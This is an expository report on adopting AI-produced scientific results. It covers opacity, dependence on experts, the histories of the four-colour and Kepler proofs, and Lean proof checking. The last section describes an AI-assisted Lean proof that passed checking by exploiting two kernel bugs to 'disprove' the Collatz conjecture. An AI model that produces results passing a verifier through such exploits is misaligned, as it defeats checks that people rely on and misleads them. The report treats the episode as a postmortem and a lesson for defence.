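# When to Adopt Scientific Conclusions That AI Reaches in Frameworks Humans Did Not Devise

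## What it means to adopt a conclusion that people cannot fully explain

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now produce scientific results that people can test and use but cannot explain. These include proofs, predicted molecules, weather forecasts, and quantities that no scientist had defined before a machine computed them. Journals, regulators and public agencies have to decide what to do with these results, often before anyone can follow the reasoning behind them.

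A result from geometry shows the problem in a mild form. The kissing number of a space is the largest number of equal, non-overlapping spheres that can all touch one central sphere of the same size. In three dimensions it is twelve. According to *Large-Scale Autonomous Discovery of Kissing Number Constructions* (2026), mathematicians know the exact number only in dimensions 1, 2, 3, 4, 8 and 24. In other dimensions they have only the best arrangement found so far and an upper limit. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) reports that AlphaEvolve, a coding agent from Google DeepMind, found an arrangement of 593 spheres in dimension 11, where the previous best had 592.

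The new arrangement is easy to check. If every sphere has radius 1, each centre lies at distance 2 from the origin, and two spheres overlap exactly when their centres are less than 2 apart. A short program can check all 175,528 pairs of centres, using exact arithmetic so that rounding cannot hide a small overlap.

AlphaEvolve's 593 points came as a list of coordinates, and a reader who checks the list can confirm that 593 spheres fit but does not learn why. In dimension 8, by contrast, the kissing number is 240 and the centres belong to a highly symmetrical grid, the E8 lattice. Up to a change of scale, 112 of them have two coordinates equal to 1 or −1 and six equal to 0. The other 128 have every coordinate equal to ½ or −½, with an even number of minus signs. A reader can rebuild the arrangement on paper from this description and see why the spheres do not overlap. Progress on the problem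 has historically relied on explicit structure of this sort.

Some mathematicians now work this way on purpose. Anthropic's model Claude devised much of the search behind *New lower bounds for kissing numbers in dimensions 32-35 and 37-39* (2026), wrote the verification programs and drafted the paper. The bounds still "do not depend on trusting the assistant", because they rest on published certificates that anyone can test with their own program. The machine-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the prime numbers, is a similar case on a far larger scale. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct and left its new ideas for others to explain.

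*Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (2026) discusses the related question of why people should go on doing science themselves if AI is more accurate and less biased than human researchers. Under that assumption, there is little dispute about using AI's answers ("Most of us would use its answers, and we should"). An institution deciding when to rely on a conclusion that people cannot fully explain, and for what, cannot assume this and has to find out whether the particular system is accurate about the particular claim.

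In this report, a framework is the set of concepts, variables and methods that people or machines use to state and justify a conclusion. Adoption is an institution's decision to rely on a conclusion for a stated purpose. An institution can adopt a conclusion to varying degrees and can reverse its decision.

### How much of the framework is human

In the kissing-number case, people supplied everything except the answer. The concepts of sphere, distance and dimension are older than computers, and so is the rule for telling a valid arrangement from an invalid one. The machine only searched, which programs have done for decades. Jedlička (2026), in *Quo Vadis?*, describes BACON, a system of the 1970s and 1980s that used rules people had written out explicitly to look for simple numerical laws relating two variables. A modern system searches far more widely, and people may be unable to follow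 its search, but its output is still a familiar kind of object that specialists can test by rules they already have.

In other cases, people pose the question and recognise the form of the answer, but the system gets from one to the other through internal representations that nobody reads. The standard example is AlphaFold, which predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein. Biologists know what a predicted shape means, since they can determine the same shape by X-ray crystallography and other laboratory methods, but they cannot follow the neural network's computation as they would a colleague's argument. No check comparable to measuring pairs of spheres can prove a predicted shape correct from the prediction alone, so confidence in it has to come from experiments or from the system's record on other proteins.

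A system may also supply the concepts, such as a variable, category or idea that had no prior human name. Humphreys (2009), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, borrows an illustration from the physicist Steven Weinberg. A computer that could follow every molecule in a glass of water would produce a huge amount of tape, and somebody would still have to recognise turbulence or temperature in it. People already have those words for water, but Humphreys adds that some simulations produce large-scale patterns that need a new description and that no one could have reached without running the program. A machine could also do the describing. *The Industrialization of Research* (2026) warns of theories that predict accurately but rest on representations no human chose, so that scientists can neither argue about them nor tell when they will fail. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's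 Footsteps?* (2026) raises a stranger possibility, that people might not recognise that a significant discovery had occurred.

The difference matters because it affects how well people know what would make a claim false. They know exactly what would make the claim about 593 spheres false, and roughly what would make a predicted protein shape false. For a claim about a machine-made variable, they may have only its predictions to check, and several accounts of what the variable is can fit the same successful predictions.

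Most past cases are either searches inside a human framework or human questions that a machine answered through unread representations. They are therefore only partial precedents for the adoption of machine-made concepts. There is a good deal to learn from them about how checks go wrong and how institutions respond. They offer less help with deciding whether a claim in unfamiliar terms means what people take it to mean, because in those cases people had mostly settled the meaning beforehand. (The boundary is not sharp. A proof can pass through intermediate objects that a machine defined for its own purposes and still end in a theorem that any number theorist can read.)

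### Degrees of adoption

Suppose a network trained on river-gauge readings computes a number, q, that matches no quantity in hydrology. In past records, the river has tended to flood within two days of q rising above 0.8.

A flood agency could treat this claim as a hypothesis worth testing and log q beside its ordinary forecasts for a few seasons. If the claim is false, the agency has lost some staff time. It could go further and use q as a tool. When q rises, the duty forecaster would send a crew to look at the embankments, but the agency would still base all its other decisions on the ordinary forecast.

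Researchers might also take the claim as a premise for further work, say by building q into a design standard for bridges. Engineers who never saw the flood records would then repeat any error in the claim, and withdrawing it would mean finding everyone who relied on it. Or the agency could use q to justify public action, such as ordering an evacuation whenever q passes 0.8. Residents who had no part in that choice would bear the consequences, and somebody would have to give them a reason.

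Some arithmetic shows why the same evidence can be enough for one of these uses and too little for another. Suppose that a flood follows 1 per cent of days, that q raises the alarm on 90 per cent of those days, and that it also raises the alarm on 5 per cent of the days that no flood follows. The chance that a flood follows an alarm is then

(0.01 × 0.90) / (0.01 × 0.90 + 0.99 × 0.05) ≈ 0.15,

or two alarms in thirteen. For a hypothesis this is superb: an alarm raises the chance of a flood about fifteenfold. For an evacuation it means that eleven orders in thirteen would empty the town for nothing. If an action costs C and averts a loss L when the flood does come, it pays on average only when L is more than about six and a half times C. Sending out a crew clears that bar easily. Evacuation may or may not, depending on the town and the river.

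The calculation doesn't require knowing what q is, but its percentages come from past floods and may not hold if conditions change. If someone builds a dam upstream, a hydrologist can say how the ordinary forecast should change, because its variables are things like rainfall and flow. With q, the only way to find out may be to wait for new data, which is hard for an agency that evacuates people based on q.

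A tool that forecasters consult every day can do more damage than a premise in a paper nobody cites, so the four uses do not rank strictly by risk. But whether to adopt a conclusion still depends on what it will be used for. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (Doboszewski and Elder, 2026) reaches a similar view. Astronomers make images of black holes by combining signals from a few radio telescopes around the world, and the data are so sparse that many very different images fit them. Doboszewski and Elder would let opaque machine-learning methods join the existing imaging algorithms, but only in contexts where other methods independently check the results. They are more worried about methods that depend on simulations of the hot plasma around Sagittarius A*, the black hole at the centre of the Milky Way, because astronomers do not fully understand those simulations either.

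### Accepting a claim and believing it

The agency can choose any of its options without anyone believing that q is a real property of rivers. Believing a claim means holding it true, which people ordinarily cannot do at will, whereas accepting a claim means deciding to reason and act as though it were true for some purpose. An engineer accepts Newton's law of gravity when calculating the load on a bridge, while believing that Einstein's theory is more accurate. Because acceptance is tied to a purpose, the agency can accept q for dispatching crews but not for evacuations without contradicting itself. It can also decide this by vote, whatever its members believe.

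Bas van Fraassen drew a well-known version of this distinction in *The Scientific Image* (1980). He held that accepting a theory requires believing only that it is right about what people can observe. Adopting a conclusion also requires some belief. An agency that evacuates a town on q must at least believe that q will keep preceding floods, or it has no good reason to take up residents' time. It can leave open why q works and whether q corresponds to anything in the river.

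A person can also believe a conclusion before an institution should adopt it. A hydrologist might be privately convinced by q after one season, and the agency might still be right to hold off because it has no settled procedure for switching q off when it fails.

### Epistemic opacity

The obstacle to explanation is usually called epistemic opacity. Humphreys, who introduced the notion to philosophy in his work on computer simulation, calls a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all the elements of the process that bear on whether its result is justified. It is essentially opaque if the person's nature makes it impossible to know them all. Humphreys argues that most simulations are essentially opaque to humans because the computations are too fast and too complex for any person or group to reproduce or understand in practice.

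The reference to a time matters because opacity may not be permanent. Humphreys was replying to the philosophers Roman Frigg and Julian Reiss, who had argued that simulations raise few if any new philosophical problems. They suggested that mathematicians might one day find exact solutions to equations that now need a computer, and that this would not change how a model relates to the world. Humphreys answered that it would, because the opacity between the model and its application would disappear. A result that nobody can explain this year may have a textbook explanation later, which is one reason to keep adoption reversible and to record what it was based on.

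The definition is also strict, since hardly anyone knows *all* the relevant elements of a process that involves a modern instrument. Opacity alone is therefore no reason to refuse a result, unless one is ready to refuse much of ordinary science too. How much opacity matters depends on which process is opaque. *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* (2026) draws on an old distinction between discovery, which may come from dreams or accidents, and justification, which has to go through evidence that people can evaluate. AlphaEvolve's search belongs to discovery, and its opacity does no harm because the justification is a few lines of geometry. With an untested protein prediction, the network is both the source of the idea and the main ground for believing it, so its opacity matters much more.

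Doboszewski and Elder use "opaque" in a broader sense, taken from Eric Winsberg's writing on climate models. In this sense, a model is opaque if the people who build and use it do not fully understand why it succeeds or fails. A neural network can be opaque in this way even when people can inspect every multiplication inside it. This kind of ignorance leaves the flood agency helpless about the dam.

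### Epistemic dependence

Scientists relied on things they could not check long before machine learning. *Epistemic Dependence* (Hardwig, 1985) bases its argument on a particle-physics paper with 99 authors. About 50 physicists spent perhaps 50 person-years collecting the data, after a similar effort on the equipment, and five groups in different places analysed the results. Hardwig wrote that many of the 99 would not even know how a given number in the article was arrived at. All were experimentalists, so none could have made the revisions to theory that the measurement might require.

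Hardwig considered a person, B, who has good reasons to think that an expert, A, is justified in believing a proposition, p. In his view, B can then rationally believe p too, even if B could never understand A's reasons. B's reasons are not evidence for p itself, since the case for p is no stronger after B hears about A than it was before. To answer the objection that an expert's word is a kind of evidence, Hardwig imagined a second expert, C, with evidence against p. A's evidence counts against C's, and B's confidence in A adds nothing to it. He concluded that a chain of appeals to authority has to end with someone who possesses the evidence. In the case of the 99 authors, only the group as a whole possesses it, which led Hardwig to suggest that people either know some things "vicariously" or know them only as a community.

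Some machine results meet the condition more clearly than others. The chain behind the 593 spheres ends with anyone who chooses to run the check. It is harder to say whether the chain behind q meets the condition. People held all of the physicists' evidence, though it was divided among many of them, and Humphreys insists that the opacity of computation has very different sources from this division of labour. No hydrologist holds the reasons that connect the gauge readings to the flood. Hydrologists have a record of how often q has been right, which resembles B's evidence about A, except that nobody here holds the reasons as A did.

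Whether such a record is enough is disputed. Computational reliabilism, a view that Doboszewski and Elder discuss sympathetically, holds that researchers may believe a system's results if its process yields trustworthy results most of the time, even if they do not understand its inner workings. But Hardwig's layperson, who cannot judge an expert's argument, can also ask whether the expert is biased, lying, or covering for colleagues, and can sometimes refuse to defer on those grounds.

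### Three kinds of criteria

Social criteria concern who vouches for a result and who is held responsible if it fails. *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm*, for instance, lists reputation and the threat of sanctions among the reasons people accept one another's explanations.

Replication criteria concern whether separate checks agree, and whether those checks are independent or share data, code or assumptions. A familiar example is a second laboratory repeating a measurement with its own instruments, and a newer one is a second program re-examining a proof.

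Interpretability criteria require people to have some understanding of a result, or of the system that produced it, before they rely on the result. *The Future of AI is Many, Not One* (2026) favours a version in which an explanation is enough if it gives colleagues the means to assess and challenge the conclusion, even if it doesn't report how the conclusion was reached.

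## Computer-assisted proofs: the four-colour theorem and the Kepler conjecture

In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken, mathematicians at the University of Illinois, announced a computer-assisted proof of the four-colour conjecture that nobody could check by hand. The conjecture, which Francis Guthrie had raised in 1852, was that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two countries with a common border have the same colour. (Each country has to be a single connected piece, and countries that meet only at a point may share a colour.) In 1879 Alfred Kempe, a barrister, published a short proof that any mathematician could read in full. It was wrong, but nobody pointed out the mistake until Percy Heawood did eleven years later.

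People devised every concept in Appel and Haken's proof, as well as its strategy, much of which goes back to Kempe. Nobody could check one part by hand, a very long series of routine calculations.

### How the four-colour proof works

If some map needed five colours, there would be a smallest such map, and every map with fewer countries would need at most four. Appel and Haken showed that this smallest map cannot exist. They drew up a list of small arrangements of countries, called configurations, and proved that the list is unavoidable, meaning that the smallest map would have to contain at least one of them. They also proved that every configuration on the list is reducible, meaning that it cannot occur in a smallest five-colour map. Together, these results prove that four colours are enough for every map.

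Kempe's list had only four entries: a country with two, three, four or five neighbours. To see why the list is unavoidable, draw a dot for each country and a line between the dots of neighbouring countries. We can assume that the lines cut the plane into triangles. With V dots, E lines and F triangles (counting the region outside), Euler's formula gives V − E + F = 2, and 3F = 2E because every line borders two triangles. Give each dot with k neighbours a "charge" of 6 − k. The charges add up to 6V − 2E, which equals 12 by the two equations. Since the total is positive, some dot has a positive charge and therefore fewer than six neighbours.

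Kempe also showed that a country with four neighbours is reducible. He removed the country and coloured the smaller map with four colours. If the neighbours use only three colours, the fourth is free for the missing country. Otherwise, suppose they are red, green, blue and yellow in order around the gap. Kempe followed every chain of red and blue countries that starts at the red neighbour. If none reaches the blue neighbour, swapping red and blue along those chains frees red for the missing country. If one does, it cuts off the green neighbour from the yellow one, so swapping green and yellow along the chains from the green neighbour frees green instead. Kempe tried a pair of such swaps for five neighbours, but the first swap can disrupt the chains that the second one needs, as the computer scientist Georges Gonthier explains in *Formal Proof*.

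Appel and Haken replaced the five-neighbour case with larger configurations. To find an unavoidable set of these, they moved charge from dot to dot by fixed rules, a method called discharging that Heinrich Heesch had introduced. In their account, they illustrate it with a single rule for maps in which every dot has at least five neighbours. A dot with exactly five neighbours gives 1/5 of a unit of charge to each neighbour that has seven or more. The total charge stays at 12, so some dot must end up with positive charge.

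- A dot with five neighbours starts at 1 and keeps some charge only if one of its neighbours has five or six neighbours itself.
- A dot with six neighbours starts at 0 and receives nothing.
- A dot with seven neighbours starts at −1. To become positive it needs at least six neighbours of the five-neighbour kind, and two of those must then be next to each other.
- A dot with eight neighbours starts at −2 and gains at most 8/5. Dots with more neighbours fall further short.

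So every such map contains two adjacent five-neighbour dots, or a five-neighbour dot next to a six-neighbour one. Neither configuration is reducible, so this rule doesn't prove anything about colours. The actual proof used 487 rules and a list of 1,482 configurations.

For each configuration, a program checked the possible colourings of the ring of countries around it. In the simplest cases it confirmed that every colouring either extends inwards or can be changed into one that does by some of Kempe's swaps. A ring of fourteen countries has almost 200,000 colourings. Appel and Haken estimated, according to Robin Wilson's history of the problem, that checking one of the harder configurations by hand would take about five years of forty-hour weeks. The computers took 1,200 hours in total. Appel and Haken did the final discharging by hand, working through some 10,000 neighbourhoods of dots.

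### How mathematicians came to accept it

Haken already knew how much could depend on one computation. In 1971 Yoshio Shimamoto, who directed the computer centre at Brookhaven National Laboratory, showed that the four-colour theorem would follow if a single configuration, the "horseshoe", were reducible in the simplest sense. Heesch recognised it as one he had listed as reducible. Shimamoto asked for a recheck anyway, and 26 hours of computing showed that it was not reducible in that sense.

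The 1976 proof was sturdier, because if a configuration failed, Appel and Haken could usually replace it with others. Appel's daughter Laurel went through 700 pages of the work and found about 800 mistakes, most of them typing errors. She corrected all but fifty herself, and the rest took five days to repair. Frank Allaire refereed the reducibility part for the journal. He had better methods than Appel and Haken and had expected to finish his own proof within months. The referees checked that part before publication by running an independent program, and it is hard to think of a better check on a computation than a competitor's program.

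Even so, many mathematicians were unhappy. When Haken lectured at a summer meeting in Toronto in 1976, the applause was polite, and people in the audience wondered aloud whether the printouts contained an error. One head of department would not let Appel and Haken meet his graduate students. Wilson joked to Dana Mackenzie, who was writing for *Science* (2005), that mathematicians over 40 could not believe a proof by computer, while those under 40 could not believe 700 pages of hand calculation. The younger group's doubt was better founded. For a master's thesis, Ulrich Schmidt verified about 40 per cent of the discharging part, which people had done by hand, and found a mistake that took Haken two weeks to correct.

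Robin Thomas's *An Update on the Four-Color Theorem* (1998) described two remaining doubts about the original proof. Nobody could verify the computer part by hand, and as far as he knew, nobody had independently verified all of the part that was supposed to be checkable by hand. Thomas, Neil Robertson, Daniel Sanders and Paul Seymour had tried to check the proof, but soon gave up and decided it would be more useful to devise their own, which they published in 1997. It follows the same overall plan, but uses 633 configurations and 32 discharging rules, and a computer checks both parts. Two of Thomas's students and a student in Slovenia wrote separate programs that confirmed the results. Thomas conceded that compilers and hardware might be faulty, but he thought a fault that gave the same wrong answer on every machine was far less likely than a human error over the same number of cases.

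John Steinberger's *An Unavoidable Set of D-Reducible Configurations* (2009) later gave another proof, using 2,822 configurations that are all reducible by the simplest method. These proofs share a strategy, so a flaw in the general theory would be a common-cause error, a mistake that several checks share because they rely on the same data, code or assumptions. But their lists of configurations and discharging rules differ, and the general theory is the part that mathematicians can read.

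Gonthier was still dissatisfied. He argued that running a program several times on the same input is weak evidence, because computer errors are usually the programmer's mistakes. In 2000 he set out to prove formally that part of the 1997 code was correct. A formal proof is written in a logical language so that a program can check every step. He succeeded, but then had to ask whether he had correctly specified what the code was meant to do. He decided that he could resolve this only by formalising the entire proof of the theorem, including both text and code. He finished in 2005, using a proof checker called Coq.

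The introduction to *Intensive use of computing resources for dominations in grids* (2020) dates the end of all doubts to that year. But at the time, every graph theorist whom Mackenzie contacted either had not heard of Gonthier's work or remained sceptical of it. Bojan Mohar did not doubt the computers but could not confirm that Gonthier had translated the human proof correctly. Gonthier himself thought that the controversy among mathematicians had perhaps already died down with Appel and Haken's corrected book of 1989 and the shorter proof. Independent recomputation and simplification therefore seem to have persuaded most specialists, with formal checking confirming an opinion they already held. Habit probably helped too, since by the mid-1990s a leading journal had decided to accept computer proofs.

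### Tymoczko's argument about surveyability

In *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979), the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that accepting the four-colour theorem as proved meant changing the concept of proof.

1. A mathematical proof is convincing, surveyable and formalisable. It is surveyable if a human mathematician can read and check it as a whole, and formalisable if someone could rewrite it as a chain of purely logical steps.
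2. No mathematician has surveyed the reducibility part of the four-colour proof, and none can.
3. Mathematicians nevertheless accept the four-colour theorem because of this proof.
4. They have therefore changed what they mean by "proof", and now admit an argument with a gap that "a well-thought-out experiment" fills.

Tymoczko regards the computer run as an experiment. In his view, mathematicians believe that all the configurations are reducible because computers they consider reliable gave that result, so their evidence is empirical.

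Paul Teller, in *Computer Proof* (1980), rejected the first premise. He argued that how surveyable a proof is depends on the reader and comes in degrees, and that nobody says a proof stops being a proof because students cannot follow it. In his view, surveying is how people find out that they have a proof, so a new way of finding out does not change what a proof is.

Another reply is that long human proofs fail the test too. The proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a catalogue of the basic building blocks of symmetry, runs to about 10,000 pages by many authors. Mathematicians announced in 1980 that it was complete, but according to Mackenzie it wasn't finished until 2004. Tymoczko could answer that mathematicians have surveyed the proof collectively, much as Hardwig's 99 physicists held their evidence collectively. But mathematicians could in principle divide up the reducibility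 checks in the same way. If each of the 1,482 configurations took one person a year, 1,482 people could finish in a year. Their result would deserve no more trust than the computer's, because people doing such work would make far more mistakes. This suggests that surveyability was valuable mainly because it usually made errors easy to find, which it no longer does for long routine calculations.

In *Computer Proof, Apriori Knowledge, and Other Minds* (1998), Tyler Burge argued against the inference that a proof relies on experiment because it relies on a computer. A mathematician working through a long proof relies on memory, but memory only preserves what the earlier steps established, and its reliability is not one of the proof's premises. Burge had argued that people may likewise accept an intelligible statement from an apparently rational source unless they have reason to doubt it, and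 he extended this to computers. Readers need their eyes to read a printout, as they do to read a journal, but on this view eyesight gives them access to the justification without being part of it. A person could then know the four-colour theorem without relying on experimental evidence, even though a computer carried out much of the proof.

If Burge is right, Tymoczko's fourth step fails. This is less help to an editor considering a computer proof, because Burge's permission lapses once there is a reason for doubt, and the horseshoe had supplied one. The editor then needs to know how reliable the program is, and finds out by having someone write a second program. Tymoczko seems to have been right that this kind of evidence had entered mathematics, but wrong that it had changed the meaning of "proof". Formality and surveyability usually go together, but Gonthier's proof is fully formal and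 its billion or so cases are no easier for a person to survey than before.

### Proof as a social process

In the same year as Tymoczko, the computer scientists De Millo, Lipton and Perlis raised a different objection to relying on machine-checked arguments. In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, they argued that a written proof alone does not make mathematicians confident of a theorem. Confidence also depends on colleagues reading the proof, explaining it to one another, using the result in their own work and noticing errors. Most theorems never get this treatment. Andrew Koenig (2014), in *Social Processes and the Design of Programming Languages*, recalls their remark that of the hundreds of thousands of theorems published each year, "only a tiny fraction" become widely understood and believed. The three predicted that formal verifications of computer programs would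 never play the role that proofs play in mathematics, because no comparable process would form around them.

The cool reception of Gonthier's proof in 2005 fits their account well, but they did not foresee that a social process could form around the checker. Gonthier defended Coq to Mackenzie by saying that it had been developed over 20 years, had about 100 active users, ran on several kinds of computer, and had code that anyone could inspect. Few people will read any one formal proof, but many have a reason to look for faults in the program that checks them all. The prediction was also about software, whose specifications are long and keep changing. The four-colour theorem fits in one sentence and has hardly changed since 1852, which makes it much easier to verify formally.

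### The Kepler conjecture

In 1611 Johannes Kepler asserted that no arrangement of equal balls is denser than the pyramid in which grocers stack oranges. That stack fills π/√18 of space, or about 74 per cent. Thomas Hales and his student Samuel Ferguson announced a proof in August 1998.

Like Appel and Haken, they listed all the possible counterexamples and ruled them out one by one. Hales divided space into cells around the balls, which reduced the problem to one ball and its close neighbours. He then described the pattern of neighbours as a network of dots and lines. A program listed every network that a counterexample could have (the original archive held over 5,000), and other programs showed that in each case the required distances and angles contradict one another. *A Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture* (Hales, Adams and colleagues, 2015) gives a toy version of this last step. To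 show that no x satisfies both x + x² ≤ 3 and x ≥ 2, it replaces x² with y and keeps only the fact that y is at least 4. Then x + y must be at least 6 and also at most 3, which is impossible.

The four-colour programs of 1997 used only whole numbers, but Hales's had to prove about a thousand inequalities between real numbers, where rounding can make a false statement appear true. His programs therefore calculated with intervals that were certain to contain the true value. For example, one can prove that x − arctan x is positive for all x from 1 to 2 by bounding its value. A crude calculation puts it between −0.11 and 1.22, which does not rule out negative values. A finer method that uses derivatives puts it between 0.108 and 0.927, which proves that it is positive.

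The *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading mathematics journal, had invited the paper. It received 250 pages of argument and three gigabytes of code and data, and appointed twelve referees. Rachel Thomas (2004) describes what followed in *Welcome to the maths lab*. After four years the chief referee, Gábor Fejes Tóth, reported that he was 99 per cent certain of the proof but that the panel could not certify it. "We failed," said Robert MacPherson, one of the editors. Everything the referees had checked was as Hales said, but there was too much to check. MacPherson quoted Ian Stewart's comparison of the proof to a telephone directory.

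Someone who checks a random tenth of a directory and finds no mistakes has good evidence that mistakes are rare, but would miss a single wrong entry nine times out of ten. A single false inequality could leave a gap in Hales's proof, so spot checks could not establish that it was correct. The referees had another reason for caution, because Wu-Yi Hsiang had claimed a proof of the same conjecture in about 1990, and Hales himself had published counterexamples to Hsiang's argument.

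The *Annals* published the theoretical part, and a more specialised journal published the computer part. The full proof appeared only in 2006, nearly eight years after submission. Under a new policy, the editors would no longer expect referees to check the computer part of a proof line by line, but would ask what the authors had done to prevent errors. Rachel Thomas reported that the journal now regarded such computations as similar to experiments, to be accepted if they met certain standards and passed consistency checks. This policy was close to the description Tymoczko had published a quarter of a century earlier.

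### Flyspeck

Hales wanted his theorem accepted without reservation. In January 2003 he announced Flyspeck, a project to produce a formal proof, partly, as he later admitted, to bypass the referees. Hales (2024) estimates in *The Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture* that the project took about 20 work-years and half a million lines of proof script. The work involved groups in Pittsburgh, Munich and Hanoi and was finished in 2014. The paper that reports it has 22 authors. Checking the inequalities alone took about 5,000 processor-hours.

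Readers do not have to trust those half a million lines, because most of the project used HOL Light, a proof checker with a kernel of a few hundred lines. The kernel is the program that decides whether each step obeys the rules of logic. Readers also do not have to take the team's word that the checks succeeded. Josef Urban and an anonymous referee repeated all the verifications, and Mark Adams replayed the main part in a separate checker.

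Readers still have to check that the formal statement means what people take the theorem to mean, a property known as statement fidelity. For the Kepler conjecture, a mathematician can do this in a few minutes without reading any of the proof. The formal theorem is that for every packing of balls of radius 1 there is a number c such that, for every r ≥ 1, a sphere of radius r around the origin contains at most πr³/√18 + cr² of the balls' centres. Each ball has 1/r³ of the sphere's volume, so dividing by r³ gives a density of at most π/√18 + c/r, apart from effects at the boundary. As r grows, c/r approaches zero, which leaves Kepler's figure of π/√18.

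The team corrected hundreds of small errors. The most significant was in the main estimate, a step in the written argument, and *A revision of the proof of the Kepler conjecture* (2009) had already repaired it. The team also found a bug in the old program that listed the networks. The bug had done no harm in 1998, but it caused an early draft of the new proof to miss two networks. The referees' 99 per cent certainty looks reasonable in hindsight, because the theorem was true but the text they had passed contained a mistake.

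Nobody has formally verified the 1998 proof of the Kepler conjecture. Hales rewrote it for the formalisation project, using a different way of dividing space and an entirely new set of inequalities. Gonthier likewise formalised the 1997 proof of the four-colour theorem, not Appel and Haken's. Both formalisations verify the theorem but leave open whether the first proof was correct, which matters little to someone who only wants to use the theorem.

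Simplification helped less with the Kepler conjecture than with the four-colour theorem. The new division of space shortened the text but lengthened the calculations, and no separate team has produced its own proof, as Robertson and his colleagues did for the four-colour theorem. Most mathematicians already believed the conjecture before 1998. The journal lowered what it asked of referees in order to accept the proof. Formal checking then removed the remaining doubt, but it took more work than most other theorems would have justified in 2014.

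One gap remains, because Hales's team translated a result from a different proof checker, Isabelle, into HOL Light by hand and entered it as an assumption. The result was Tobias Nipkow and Gertrud Bauer's verification of the list of networks. Hales calls this translation the weakest link in the project. In 2018 three colleagues took steps towards redoing the verification inside HOL Light, which might need 3,000 hours of computing. Someone would still have to check that their translation agrees with Hales's.

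## Proof checkers in 2026 and the false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

In 2026 Anthropic's AI formalised Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days (Hales, *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, 2026). It wrote 13 million lines, about 26 times as many as Hales's team needed for the Kepler conjecture. No panel of referees could read that much, so anyone who relies on the result relies mostly on the program that checked it.

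That program was Lean, the proof assistant most popular with mathematicians. Leonardo de Moura introduced it in 2013 while working at Microsoft. More than 700 contributors have formalised nearly 300,000 theorems in its shared library, Mathlib, and a new proof can cite any of those theorems.

### How Lean checks a proof

In Lean, every expression has a type. The type of 3, for instance, is "natural number". A mathematical statement is also a type, and a proof of the statement is any expression of that type. A proof of "A and B" is a pair containing a proof of A and a proof of B. A proof of "if A, then B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B.

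To prove "if A and B, then B and A", we write a function that takes a pair and returns its two halves in the opposite order. The kernel works out the function's type. The input is a proof of A followed by a proof of B, so the output is a proof of B followed by a proof of A, as the statement requires. If we had forgotten to swap the halves, the types would not match and the kernel would reject the proof. Some proofs are just calculation. LambdaClass' *The hitchhiker's guide to reading Lean 4 theorems* explains that to check 1 + 1 = 2, the kernel computes both sides, gets 2 each time and accepts the proof.

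People rarely write these expressions out in full. They give Lean short commands called tactics, such as an instruction to simplify a formula or argue by induction, and Lean builds the expression. Subramanian's MIT lecture notes, *Lean* (2026), describe the design as a small trusted kernel that checks untrusted proofs. A tactic may be faulty, or an AI may have found the proof by trial and error, but this doesn't matter as long as the kernel checks the finished expression correctly.

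To guard against mistakes in its kernel, Lean can export a finished proof for other kernels to check. The best known of these is nanoda, which Chris Bailey wrote in a different programming language from the official kernel. In slides from June 2026, the developers of Lean (2026) explained that a disagreement between two independent kernels reveals bugs that neither would catch alone. For the same reason, the referees of the four-colour proof ran a program of their own.

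### The Collatz episode

According to the Collatz conjecture, which is nearly a century old, you will eventually reach 1 from any positive whole number if you keep halving it when it is even and multiplying it by three and adding one when it is odd. Starting from 6, for example, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1.

On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a Lean proof, produced with the help of AI, that the Collatz conjecture is false. The official kernel accepted it, and so did a copy of nanoda that was a week out of date. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of "False", Lean's name for a statement that can never hold. Every statement follows from a contradiction, so the same method could also have produced an accepted proof that the conjecture is true.

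*Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) attributes the false proof's acceptance to two unrelated flaws. Lean's official kernel skipped a check on part of one complicated kind of definition. Nanoda made that check, but its old version failed to verify a name in a different kind of expression. The proof put something that the old nanoda would accept in the part of the definition that the official kernel did not check. Jeremy Chen had reported the nanoda flaw, and it had been fixed, about a week before anyone reported the flaw in Lean. Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence but could not rule out that the AI model had seen Chen's report.

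Lean's developers released a fix an hour after Gopinathan's report. The old version of nanoda had also accepted the false proof, so the Lean (2026) release note of 28 July advised anyone who might receive malicious proofs to update both Lean and nanoda. A third kernel, lean4lean, had the same flaw as the official kernel because its author had ported that part of the official code. This was a common-cause error, so agreement between those two kernels was no evidence that the shared code was correct.

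Ordinary use of Lean could not trigger the flaw, because Lean's front end checks each definition before passing it to the kernel and would have caught the problem. Kumar's proof used a program that sent a definition straight to the kernel. Some users suggested banning such programs. De Moura called this misguided, because an attacker could bypass the front end by other means, and the kernel has to reject bad proofs on its own.

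The episode did little harm, partly because a claimed disproof of a famous conjecture was bound to attract close scrutiny. An obscure lemma that relied on the same flaw might have gone unexamined for much longer.

### Whether a second checker helps

De Moura concluded that independent kernels still work, because it took two distinct bugs in two programs to get the false proof through. Lawrence Paulson, the original developer of the proof assistant Isabelle, drew nearly the opposite lesson. In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), he wrote that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had detected an error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed, and that nanoda had not detected this one.

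Paulson also objected that Lean uses a lot of memory, because it has to keep the full proof expression so that other programs can recheck it. He compared this to towing a spare car everywhere in case of a breakdown, only to find that the spare does not start either. In HOL Light, the checker that Hales's team used, only a few functions in the kernel can create a theorem, so the proof need not be stored. Its kernel also rests on very few assumptions. Outside the kernel, users derive complicated kinds of definition from basic principles, which is tedious but cannot introduce a contradiction. Lean builds such definitions into the kernel, and that is where its flaw was.

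Paulson seems right that a simpler kernel would have prevented this particular failure, though he conceded that Isabelle has had bugs too. His argument against second checkers is weaker, because a current copy of nanoda would have rejected the Collatz proof. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI later used an AI specialised in cybersecurity to search the official kernel for further mistakes. It found several, and de Moura reports that nanoda caught all of them. A proof exploiting any of them would therefore have failed the second check, though this does not quite refute Paulson, since the AI found the mistakes first.

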